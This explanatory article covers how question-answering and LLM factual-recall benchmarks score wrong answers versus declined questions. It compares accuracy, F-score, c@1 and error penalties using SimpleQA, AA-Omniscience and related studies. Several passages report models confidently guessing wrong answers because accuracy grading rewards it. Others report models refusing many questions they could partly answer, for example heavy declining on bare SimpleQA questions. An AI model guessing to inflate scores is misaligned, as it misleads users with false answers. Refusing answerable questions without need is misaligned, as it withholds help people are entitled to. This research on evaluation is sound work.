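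The threshold is the same for every candidate, whatever else is in the list. It also works for questions with several correct answers, because expected scores add up even when one answer being right makes another more likely. Under F1, whether another name is worth adding depends on the names already listed.

An evaluator who also cares about order can combine the cost with reciprocal rank. For a question with one correct answer, a correct name in position j then earns 1/j, and the threshold becomes

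p > cj/(1 + cj)

The threshold for listing a city rises with each position. With c = 0.1, it is 0.09 for the first city, 0.17 for the second and 0.23 for the third, so the model should list Vienna and Prague but not Graz.

### Separating "no answer exists" from "I don't know"

If only wrong names are penalised, an empty list scores 0 for Mauritius as well as for the composer. A model that has learned that Mauritius has no neighbours then scores no higher than one that has no information about the island. The evaluator can fix this by accepting "no answer exists" as a reply that scores 1 if true and −c if false. An empty list then means only "I don't know". With c = 1, a model that assigns a 60% probability to there being no answer should reply "no answer exists", for an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

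The evaluator should accept "no answer exists" only when it is the sole entry. Otherwise the hedge from TREC would work again. If one question in ten is unanswerable and c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.09, so adding "no answer exists" to every list would still raise the expected score.

In the first LM-KBC challenge, one team made the same separation inside its system. Singhania and colleagues report that, before querying BERT for a person's place or cause of death, the system compared the probabilities of "dead" and "alive" as the next word in a sentence about the person. It ran that query only if "dead" was more likely, and this improved the results.

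### Which probability goes into the rule?

The stopping rule needs the probability that each candidate is correct, which is not the same as the probability that the model writes it next. Singhania and colleagues illustrate the difference with BERT's guesses for neighbouring countries. For Vietnam, BERT gave 12.1% to Cambodia and 10.7% to China, which are both correct, and 10.1% to India, which is wrong. For Germany, it gave only 2.2% to Belgium, which is correct. Any cutoff low enough to keep Belgium would therefore also accept India as a neighbour of Vietnam.

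Part of the problem is that the probabilities for the next word have to add up to 100%. Germany has nine neighbours, so even a model that was certain of all nine could give them only about 11% each on average. The probabilities that each country is a neighbour don't have to add up to 100%, so all nine could be close to it.

Participants therefore looked for other stopping rules. The winner among the BERT systems kept a candidate if its probability was at least 80% of the previous candidate's. For the composer, this rule would stop after Vienna, because Prague's probability is only 36% of Vienna's. It would not have helped with the numbers above for Vietnam, where India's probability is 94% of China's. But the winning team had also trained BERT further and used different prompts, and its system reached an F1 of 55%. Other teams tuned a separate cutoff for each relation. Singhania and colleagues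 concluded that separate cutoffs were necessary because BERT's confidence varied so much between relations.

### Prompts that ask for exactly k answers

A stopping rule can't work if the prompt demands a fixed number of answers. The Dominican Republic borders only Haiti, so a model that must name exactly three neighbours can either add two false names or write "none" twice. If it writes "none", the evaluator again has to decide what "none" means. Tian and colleagues' prompt has the same limitation when a model has fewer than k plausible candidates, because it asks for the model's "k best guesses".

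Subtracting points for wrong names would be unfair under such a prompt, because it would penalize models for following the instruction. With c = 1, a model that lists five cities as requested has an expected score of −3.16 on the composer question, while a model with the same knowledge that ignores the request and writes only "Vienna" has 0.10.

An evaluator who wants to penalize wrong names can instead ask for "up to k" answers, state the penalty and allow an empty list. Or the evaluator can keep the fixed number and ask for a probability with each answer, as Tian and colleagues do. The evaluator then applies the threshold after the model replies, so one list works for several values of c. If the model gives the composer's five cities with the probabilities above, the evaluator keeps three cities for c = 0.1, one for c = 1 and none for c = 3.

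This depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are. Suppose the model assigns Vienna a probability of 0.80, but answers with that stated probability are right only 55% of the time. At c = 3, the evaluator would keep Vienna, and the answer would lose 0.80 points on average, while an empty list would lose nothing.

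## How is a declined question counted when one answer is requested?

When the evaluator asks for a single answer, which of two models ranks higher can depend on how a declined question is scored relative to a wrong answer.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and declines 45. Let R, W and D be the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions, and N the total number of questions. The last column of the table shows the probability of being right above which a guess has a higher expected score than declining.

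| Rule | Formula | A | B | A guess pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R/N | 45% | 40% | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | R/(R + W) | 47% | 73% | R/(R + W): 0.47 for A, 0.73 for B |
| F-score | 2R/(N + R + W) | 0.46 | 0.52 | F/2: 0.23 for A, 0.26 for B |
| c@1 | R × (N + D)/N² | 0.47 | 0.58 | R/(N + D − 1): 0.43 for A, 0.28 for B |
| Net score | 100 × (R − W)/N | −5 | +25 | 0.50 |
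| Error penalty L = 3 | 100 × (R − 3W)/N | −105 | −5 | 0.75 |

Model A leads only on accuracy. With a penalty of 3 points per error, both models score below 0, which is what a model would get by declining all 100 questions.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 differ in much the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

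### Why a guess always pays under accuracy

Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best reply under right-or-wrong grading. They assume that every reply scores either 1 or 0, that every abstention scores 0, and that at least one of a finite number of plausible replies scores 1. Even if the model can't identify that reply, the probabilities it assigns to each reply scoring 1 must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above 0. The reply with the highest probability therefore has a positive expected score, while an abstention has an expected score of 0.

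A model can raise its expected score by guessing a person's birthday even if it considers all 365 dates equally likely. Any date it names has an expected score of 1/365. Over 365 such questions, it would get about one right and 364 wrong, and its expected accuracy would still be higher than that of a model that declined every time.

Unanswerable questions don't change the result if "no answer exists" counts as an answer that can be right or wrong. "I don't know" still gets no points. The proof no longer applies if the protocol converts "I don't know" into an empty list and marks it correct, because "I don't know" can then get the point.

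The proof is about the best strategy for a given score, but whether training leads models to adopt that strategy is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, because developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, had similarly complained that accuracy and MRR favoured question answering systems that always responded, so developers had little reason to build a component that checks an answer before returning it.

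To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in 2025:

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams)
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH (mathematics)
- IFEval (following instructions)
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR (reasoning)
- SWE-bench (programming)
- Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields)
- WildBench (real user conversations)

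Only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there a guess can score higher than "I don't know". Its graders use a ten-point scale on which a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this measure can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. A model that answers every question wrongly and states a confidence of 0% each time has a calibration error of 0.

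The survey is better evidence about the general incentives on developers than about factual benchmarks. Most of the ten benchmarks it covers test reasoning, mathematics, programming or instruction following, and in some of these fields users rarely want an "I don't know". The main benchmarks for factual recall record abstentions separately, though they combine the counts in different ways.

### SimpleQA and the F-score

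SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei and colleagues hired people to write questions with a single answer that doesn't change over time. The writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. A second person then answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers agreed. Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or have two correct answers.

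A few words can change a reply's label from "incorrect" to "not attempted". One example in the grader's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the gold answer is Malia and Sasha. The reply "Malia" is labeled incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and adds that the model isn't sure about the other daughter is labeled not attempted. Which of the two labels a reply gets doesn't affect accuracy, but it affects every other score in the table.

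Wei and colleagues wanted a single number that reflects both accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, so they took the harmonic mean of the two and called it the F-score. (This is a different quantity from the F1 of a list, although the formula is the same.) It simplifies to

F = 2R/(N + R + W)

The denominator of F is the number of questions plus the number of attempts, so an attempted question counts twice and a declined one once. If a model answers every question, F equals its accuracy.

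To find out when a guess pays, take a model that is about to decline a question, and let F be its score if it does. If it guesses instead, the denominator grows by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong. With a probability p of being right, the guess adds 2p to the expected numerator. The expected score rises if

2(R + p)/(N + R + W + 1) > 2R/(N + R + W)

which simplifies to

p > R/(N + R + W) = F/2

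Wei and colleagues describe a weaker version of this problem. They write that if a model's performance is below 50%, it should always guess when it is at least 50% sure. They correctly prove in an appendix that a guess with a probability above one half of being right raises the expected score, whatever the other counts are, so the condition about performance is unnecessary. But the exact threshold is F/2, which is below 0.5 for every model with an imperfect score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in their tests, which puts its threshold at 0.19. A guess four times as likely to be wrong as right would still have raised its expected score.

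Model B can exploit this too. Suppose its best guess has a 30% chance of being right on each of ten questions it declined. Answering them would add, on average, three right answers and seven wrong ones. Its F-score would rise slightly, from 0.516 to 0.521, while its net score would fall from 25 to 21.

The F-score can also hide large differences in how often models are wrong. Wei and colleagues give an example of two models that both score about 30%. One answers every question and gets 30% right. The other gets 19% of all questions right, but 80% of those it attempts. Their net scores would be −40 and about +14.

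### Recent scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

When Wei and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, the best model they tested, o1-preview, had an accuracy of 42.7%. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four newer models on the same questions without telling them how errors would be scored. The table gives their accuracy and net score. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

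| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | +43 | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | +5 | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | +2 | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | +7 | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro has by far the highest accuracy and net score, even though it declined almost no questions. Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on accuracy but slightly ahead of both on net score. At L = 3, all four models would score below 0.

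SimpleQA Verified is a smaller, corrected version of SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues at Google found that the original contained many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed similar questions, balanced the topics and checked the gold answers against several sources. For numerical questions, they specified a range of acceptable answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score was 55.1% on the full original set and 58.4% after these corrections. They then dropped the easiest questions to leave 1,000, which lowered the score to 55.6%. That was the highest score at the benchmark's launch in September 2025.

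Haas and colleagues kept the F-score but revised the grader's instructions. To find weak points, they had the old grader label each reply ten times and read the replies on which the labels disagreed most. One question asks how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department, and the gold answer is 7. A model replied that the show never gives the exact number but that it was a very long time. This could be a cautious refusal or a false claim about the show. The reply gets no points under accuracy with either label, but with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, its score differs by three points depending on the label.

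### Crediting declined questions at the model's own accuracy

Peñas and Rodrigo object to fixed values such as +1, 0 and −1 because they consider them arbitrary. To show what these values imply, they rescale the net score so that it runs from 0 to 1:

0.5 × (R − W)/N + 0.5 = R/N + 0.5 × D/N

This ranks the models in the same order as before, but a declined question counts as half a correct answer. Peñas and Rodrigo see no reason why it should be half, or why a weak system should get as much credit for declining as a strong one.

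Their alternative, c@1, treats declined questions as if the system had answered them with its overall accuracy:

c@1 = (R + D × R/N)/N

Model B has an accuracy of 40%, so its 45 declined questions add the equivalent of 18 right answers, which brings its score to 0.58. Model A's 5 declined questions add only 2.25. A system that always answers gets a score equal to its accuracy, and a system that never answers gets 0.

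They also considered giving each declined question a credit equal to the accuracy on attempted questions. The whole score would then equal that accuracy, so a system could get 100% by answering only the question it was surest of. Another option was a credit equal to the share of attempted answers that were wrong. A system could then score 99% on 100 questions by answering one wrongly and declining the other 99.

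The threshold for guessing under c@1 follows in the same way as for the F-score. If the model guesses on one of its D declined questions, its expected number of right answers rises by p and its number of declined questions falls by 1. The guess pays if

(R + p) × (N + D − 1) > R × (N + D)

which simplifies to

p > R/(N + D − 1)

This threshold is 0.43 for model A and 0.28 for model B. If both models are 35% sure of an answer, the expected c@1 score is higher if the cautious model guesses and the reckless one declines. This difference is hard to justify, because a wrong answer does the same harm to a user whichever model gives it. The fixed values that Peñas and Rodrigo call arbitrary are at least the same for every model.

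Their test on real systems shows that c@1 can separate systems with the same accuracy. It used 44 submissions to a 2009 competition that asked 500 questions about European legislation and allowed systems to decline. One Romanian submission got 237 questions right and 156 wrong, and declined 107. Another answered every question and got 236 right and 264 wrong. Both had an accuracy of 0.47, but their c@1 scores were 0.58 and 0.47. c@1 also separated systems about as reliably as the alternatives. In random samples of 250 questions, it showed a difference large enough for 95% confidence in 58% of comparisons between systems, compared with 55% for accuracy and 59% for net score.

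The organisers also let systems submit their best candidate for a question they had declined. The organisers could then check whether declining had avoided an error or discarded a correct answer, which they couldn't tell from the three counts alone.

For two of the models in Wei and colleagues' results from 2024, the winner depends on the rule.

| Rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
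| Accuracy | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| c@1 | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Net score | −22.6 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%. GPT-4o's lead is smaller under the F-score, the two are nearly equal under c@1, and Claude is clearly ahead under the net score.

### Subtracting points for wrong answers

The penalty for wrong names in a list also works for a single answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right pays if

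p > t = L/(1 + L)

This threshold doesn't depend on how the model did on other questions, which is the main advantage over the F-score and c@1.

Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* dealt with recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the probability of its best guess is too low, and the cutoff depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

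An evaluator can get the same effect without negative scores by giving partial credit for declining. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, then subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Giving 0.75 points for declining is therefore equivalent to deducting 3 points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer the partial-credit version because it is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

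A model's total is positive only if its accuracy on attempted questions is above t. Model B gets 73% of its attempted questions right, so it scores higher than a model that always declines if the penalty is below about 2.67. For Model A, which gets 47% right, the penalty must be below 0.9.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without tools and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

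The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has a fourth label, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the gold answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A partially correct answer earns 0, the same as an abstention.

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above 0, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but they gave more wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the always-declining model's odd ranking as a limitation and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. To beat the always-declining model, a model would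 then need to get just over a third of its attempted questions right, instead of just over half.

The best models now score far above 0. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

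The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. The rate is 91% for model A and 25% for model B. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply 68% right and 22% wrong.

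Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 therefore depends on the penalty. By these estimates, the two models would tie at a penalty of about half a point, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as an alternative. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were lower.

### Ranking questions by confidence

In 2002, TREC had systems rank their responses to all 500 questions by confidence instead of letting them decline. Voorhees' *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* calls the measure based on this ranking the confidence-weighted score.

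This score is the average, over all positions in the order, of the share of correct responses up to that position:

score = (1/N) × (C₁/1 + C₂/2 + … + C_N/N)

Here Cᵢ is the number of correct responses among the first i. Suppose a system answers four questions and gets two right. If the right answers come first, its score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4)/4 ≈ 0.79. If they come last, it is (0/1 + 0/2 + 1/3 + 2/4)/4 ≈ 0.21. The system's accuracy is 50% in both cases.

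A run could beat a clearly more accurate one by better ordering its answers by confidence. Voorhees reports that one run beat another despite answering 19 fewer questions correctly (54.2% against 58.0%).

But the score doesn't discourage guessing, because a system has to respond to every question and a wild guess ranked last can raise the score but not lower it. Many systems returned NIL when they couldn't find an answer and ranked those responses last, so in practice they used NIL to mean "I don't know". As with a ranked list of candidates, a user can't tell from the order alone which responses to trust.

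The score also weights the questions very unequally. With 500 questions, a correct response in first place counts towards all 500 terms of the average, while one in last place counts towards only the final term, and the first is worth about 3,400 times as much as the last. A disagreement between assessors about a response near the top can therefore change the result noticeably. In Voorhees' test with different assessors, the average correlation with the official ranking was 0.930 for this score, compared with 0.945 for the number of correct answers. Two systems' scores also had to differ by at least 0.07 for the risk of ranking them in the wrong order to fall below 5%. TREC went back to scoring by accuracy the following year.

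Peñas and Rodrigo describe another early measure, K1, which adds up a system's stated confidence in its right answers, subtracts its stated confidence in its wrong ones and divides by the number of questions. A confidence of 0 amounts to declining. K1 gives systems a reason to exaggerate their confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.28 if the system states a confidence of 0.7, but 0.40 if it states 1. If the chance is below 50%, the system should state 0. A system that maximises K1 therefore states only 0 or 1, which reduces K1 to the net score.

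### Who should set the penalty?

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a false figure for a lift's weight limit. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty above 0 is compatible with that ranking. The AA-Omniscience prompt likewise tells models to prefer admitting ignorance to giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify how strongly, so a model can't infer from the prompt that the threshold for answering is 50%.

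The person who depends on the answers is in the best position to judge what an error costs, and the designer of a benchmark usually doesn't know who that will be. The designer can help by publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined questions separately, so that readers can apply their own penalty. For two models, readers can also calculate the penalty at which they tie:

L = (difference in right answers)/(difference in wrong answers)

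For models A and B this is 5/35, or about 0.14. Model A is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.14, and model B is better if it is between 0.14 and 2.67. Above 2.67, neither model is worth using on these questions.

This calculation assumes that the models would behave the same way under every penalty. A model told that the penalty was 3 might decline more often and score above 0. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, and testing each model with several penalties. They concede that this is less realistic, since users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers.

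Errors in a benchmark's gold answers limit how high a useful penalty can be. If the gold answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point it should have earned and also receives the penalty L, which lowers its score by 1 + L in total. With 3% faulty gold answers, a model that answered every question correctly could lose up to 3 points out of 100 on accuracy, 6 on net score, 12 at L = 3 and 30 at L = 9. An evaluator who tests models for uses where errors have very serious consequences therefore needs cleaner gold answers than one who only measures accuracy.

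## How far do refusals change measured accuracy?

One added instruction can change which of two models scores higher. On SimpleQA questions without added instructions, o4-mini scored 20.6% and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01).

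| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini had answered nearly everything from the start, so the instruction changed little. GPT-5-mini had declined almost two thirds of the questions, and every one of them counted as a miss.

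### How many of the added guesses are right?

The gain from such an instruction is the product of two quantities:

gain in accuracy = share of questions newly answered × accuracy on those questions

GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the added answers were right (5.8/61.7). This assumes that the instruction didn't affect accuracy on the questions the model was already answering. o4-mini, which had few refusals to convert, is a rough check on that assumption, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. If GPT-5-mini's earlier answers shifted by that much in either direction, the estimate would lie between 8.8% and 10.0%. Comparing the two runs question by question would give the number of added answers that were right without this assumption.

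GPT-5-mini had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When it answered the ones it had declined, it gave almost ten wrong answers for each right one, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as a refusal, so getting only 7% of the new answers right would have been enough to overtake o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues gave the same instruction to four larger models. They also tested the reverse, a procedure that adds refusals. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two replies are consistent. The procedure outputs the first reply if they are and "I don't know" if they aren't. The table gives the results on SimpleQA. The numbers of wrong answers are again calculated from rounded accuracies and net scores.

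| Model | Accuracy, told to guess | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, with consistency check | Wrong, question only | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 gained much accuracy from the instruction to guess. It had declined about a third of the questions, and its deficit to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. If it then answered nearly all the questions it had declined, about 27% of its new answers were right, three times GPT-5-mini's rate. It gained more accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it had declined half as many questions. An evaluator therefore can't correct a model's accuracy from its refusal rate alone, because the share of declined questions a model would get right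 differs so much between models.

The consistency check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points without changing the models' parameters. Between a fifth and a third of the answers it withheld were right. It opened a six-point gap in accuracy between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which had been level. For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with 7 right ones. Many users would accept that trade, but a developer judged on accuracy would have to leave the check out.

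### Epoch AI's new instruction

On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, began adding an instruction to every question in its runs of SimpleQA Verified, asking models to guess. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". It tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", then asks for a single best guess. Generality Labs recommended the change and helped Epoch AI develop the wording. To choose it, they tested nine candidate instructions and the bare question on 12 models, using all 1,000 questions each time.

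When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models Epoch AI reran with an added instruction, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused so many of the bare questions that it could not have scored above 18%, however many answers it knew. The success rates from SimpleQA can be used to roughly estimate how much the instruction changes accuracy. If between 9% and 27% of the new guesses are right, the rates for GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, average accuracy rises by only 1 to 4 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rises by 7 to 22. These estimates are only rough because the questions in SimpleQA Verified are not quite the same, but they suggest that the instruction makes little difference for most models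 and a large one for a few.

Refusal rates also differed between models when SimpleQA was new. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* notes that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length before they reply, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know the answer. If so, scoring by accuracy alone penalises a model for a useful ability.

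The change matters more to Epoch AI than it would to Google, which maintains the official leaderboard. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret, while Google uses the F-score, which penalizes refusals less. By the F-score, GPT-5-mini would have beaten o4-mini on SimpleQA with either prompt, by 23% to 21% with the question alone and by 22% to 20% with the instruction to guess. So the reversal at the start of this section requires both a prompt that allows refusals and a metric that counts them as errors.

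### Prompts that offer a way out

Other researchers have instead changed the prompt to make refusals more likely. An early example, *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, aimed to turn the facts in GPT-3 into a database with as few false entries as possible. Five of the ten worked examples in its prompt ended in "Don't know", including one about Ferydoon Zandi's birthplace.

A refusal adds nothing to the database, so the method gives up some true facts to keep out false ones. The researchers reported precision and the number of verified facts, because accuracy would be the wrong measure for this purpose and nobody had the complete list of true facts needed to calculate recall. Between 82% and 92% of the extracted facts were correct. Refusals alone don't explain this precision, because the system also rejected any answer that didn't appear under at least two wordings of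 the relation.

A multiple-choice test can include a refusal as an option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judge conclusions as true or false, then judge them again with "Unknown" as a third choice. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the items. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell the most, dropping from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two sets of items.

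On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same change lowered accuracy by only about one point on average, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. These sets include medical and general knowledge questions, whereas the true/false items are logic problems that supply all the premises. The large effect therefore comes from reasoning tasks, and the effect is small on the tests closest to factual recall.

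Ling and colleagues argue that many of the refusals don't reflect real uncertainty. They removed the "Unknown" option and reran the items for which a model had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model either solves an item or guesses at random, it solved about a third of these items (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). The "Unknown" option therefore hid some ability, but the models may have been unable to solve most of these items.

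Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" worked almost as well, so the presence of a third option was apparently enough. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

It is less clear that the models were declining to answer. The two collections of logic problems also contain items whose premises don't settle the conclusion, so "Unknown" can be a claim about the problem, although Ling and colleagues left those items out of this comparison. When the models were asked why they had chosen "Unknown", their explanations cited the problem rather than their own limits in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge. It also fits a simpler account, in which "Unknown" was a wrong answer about the premises, much as "none" is a wrong answer about the neighbours of the Dominican Republic. On that account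 the models weren't refusing, though accuracy falls by the same amount either way.

The best evidence for short factual questions comes from Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, on 500 questions from two trivia collections. The models declined 4% of the questions on average when given only the question. They declined 54% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'".

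The effect on refusals varied by model. The final version of OLMo 2 7B went from declining 1% of the questions to declining 81%, while Phi-4, a larger model that Moon tested separately, went only from 6% to 18%. When the prompt ruled out refusals, all twelve smaller models got at least 35% of the trivia questions right. OLMo 2 can't have scored above 19% when it declined 81% of them, so the one line in the prompt lowered its accuracy by about 16 points or more.

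The line both mentions a refusal and limits the form of the reply, and either could have made refusals more common. In a related test with a scoring rule in the prompt, asking for a short reply cut refusals from 20% to 9%, so mentioning a refusal is the more likely cause.

### How does a grader recognise a refusal?

Refusals are harder to count in free text than when a model gives a fixed response such as "I abstain", because few models stop after "I don't know". Most go on to add related information, suggest where to look, or name a possible answer anyway.

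Haas and colleagues found several kinds of reply that the original SimpleQA grader labelled inconsistently. One question asks for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, and the gold answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. The model replied that it could find no such player in the databases it had access to, and that he might have played at a lower level or under a slightly different name. This is a refusal if read as a report that the search failed, but a reader could also take it as wrongly suggesting that the player doesn't exist.

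A hedged guess such as "I'm not certain, but it may be Vienna" contains both an answer and an expression of doubt. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can recall should grade the city, while one who wants to know whether the model warns its users has a reason to record the doubt as well. With only three labels, the grader can record only one of the two, and leaving out a correct city lowers the measured accuracy.

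Partial answers can get either label, as the example of Barack Obama's daughters showed. The original SimpleQA grader also has trouble with near misses. When asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, a model replied 180, and the gold answer is 200. The reply was clearly not a refusal, but the labels disagreed about whether it was right.

A grader may well mark an empty reply as not attempted, even when the cause was a technical fault or a length limit that cut the model off before it reached the answer. An evaluator who doesn't separate such cases will report them as caution by the model. Moon, who capped most replies at 256 tokens, checked that one of the study's main results held however the truncated replies were counted.

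Two common ways to detect refusals automatically are a model grader, which reads the whole reply and judges whether it attempts an answer, and a fixed rule, which searches for phrases such as "I don't know". Moon compared the two on 240 randomly chosen replies. Moon and a Claude model independently labelled each reply without knowing which model had written it or how the graders had judged it, and Moon then settled the disagreements.

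| Grader | Method | Agreement with the settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Reads the reply, with SimpleQA's grading instructions | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reads the reply | 95.4% |
| Fixed rule | Looks for a refusal phrase in the first sentence and for accepted names | 83.8% |

The main model grader misjudged 7 of 240 replies, and the fixed rule misjudged 39. Moon also examined 60 replies on which the two disagreed. The model grader matched the settled labels on 52 of them and the fixed rule on 6. Some of the rule's errors concern correctness, since a list of accepted names misses paraphrases, and its 83.8% accuracy reflects these as well as its other errors.

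The rule is especially likely to miss refusals that come late or never use a standard phrase. In Moon's main runs, 12.7% of the replies contained a refusal in the first sentence, and only the model grader classified another 7.7% as refusals. For three of the four model families, nearly every refusal was of the second kind, so the fixed rule found almost none. For one further model, the two methods gave refusal rates of 20% and 1%.

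All 240 replies in this audit come from prompts that stated a scoring rule and told the model when to abstain. Models may phrase their refusals differently when they get only a question. The labels are also largely one person's judgment. Still, the 13-point gap between a model grader and a fixed rule is too large for either limitation to explain easily.

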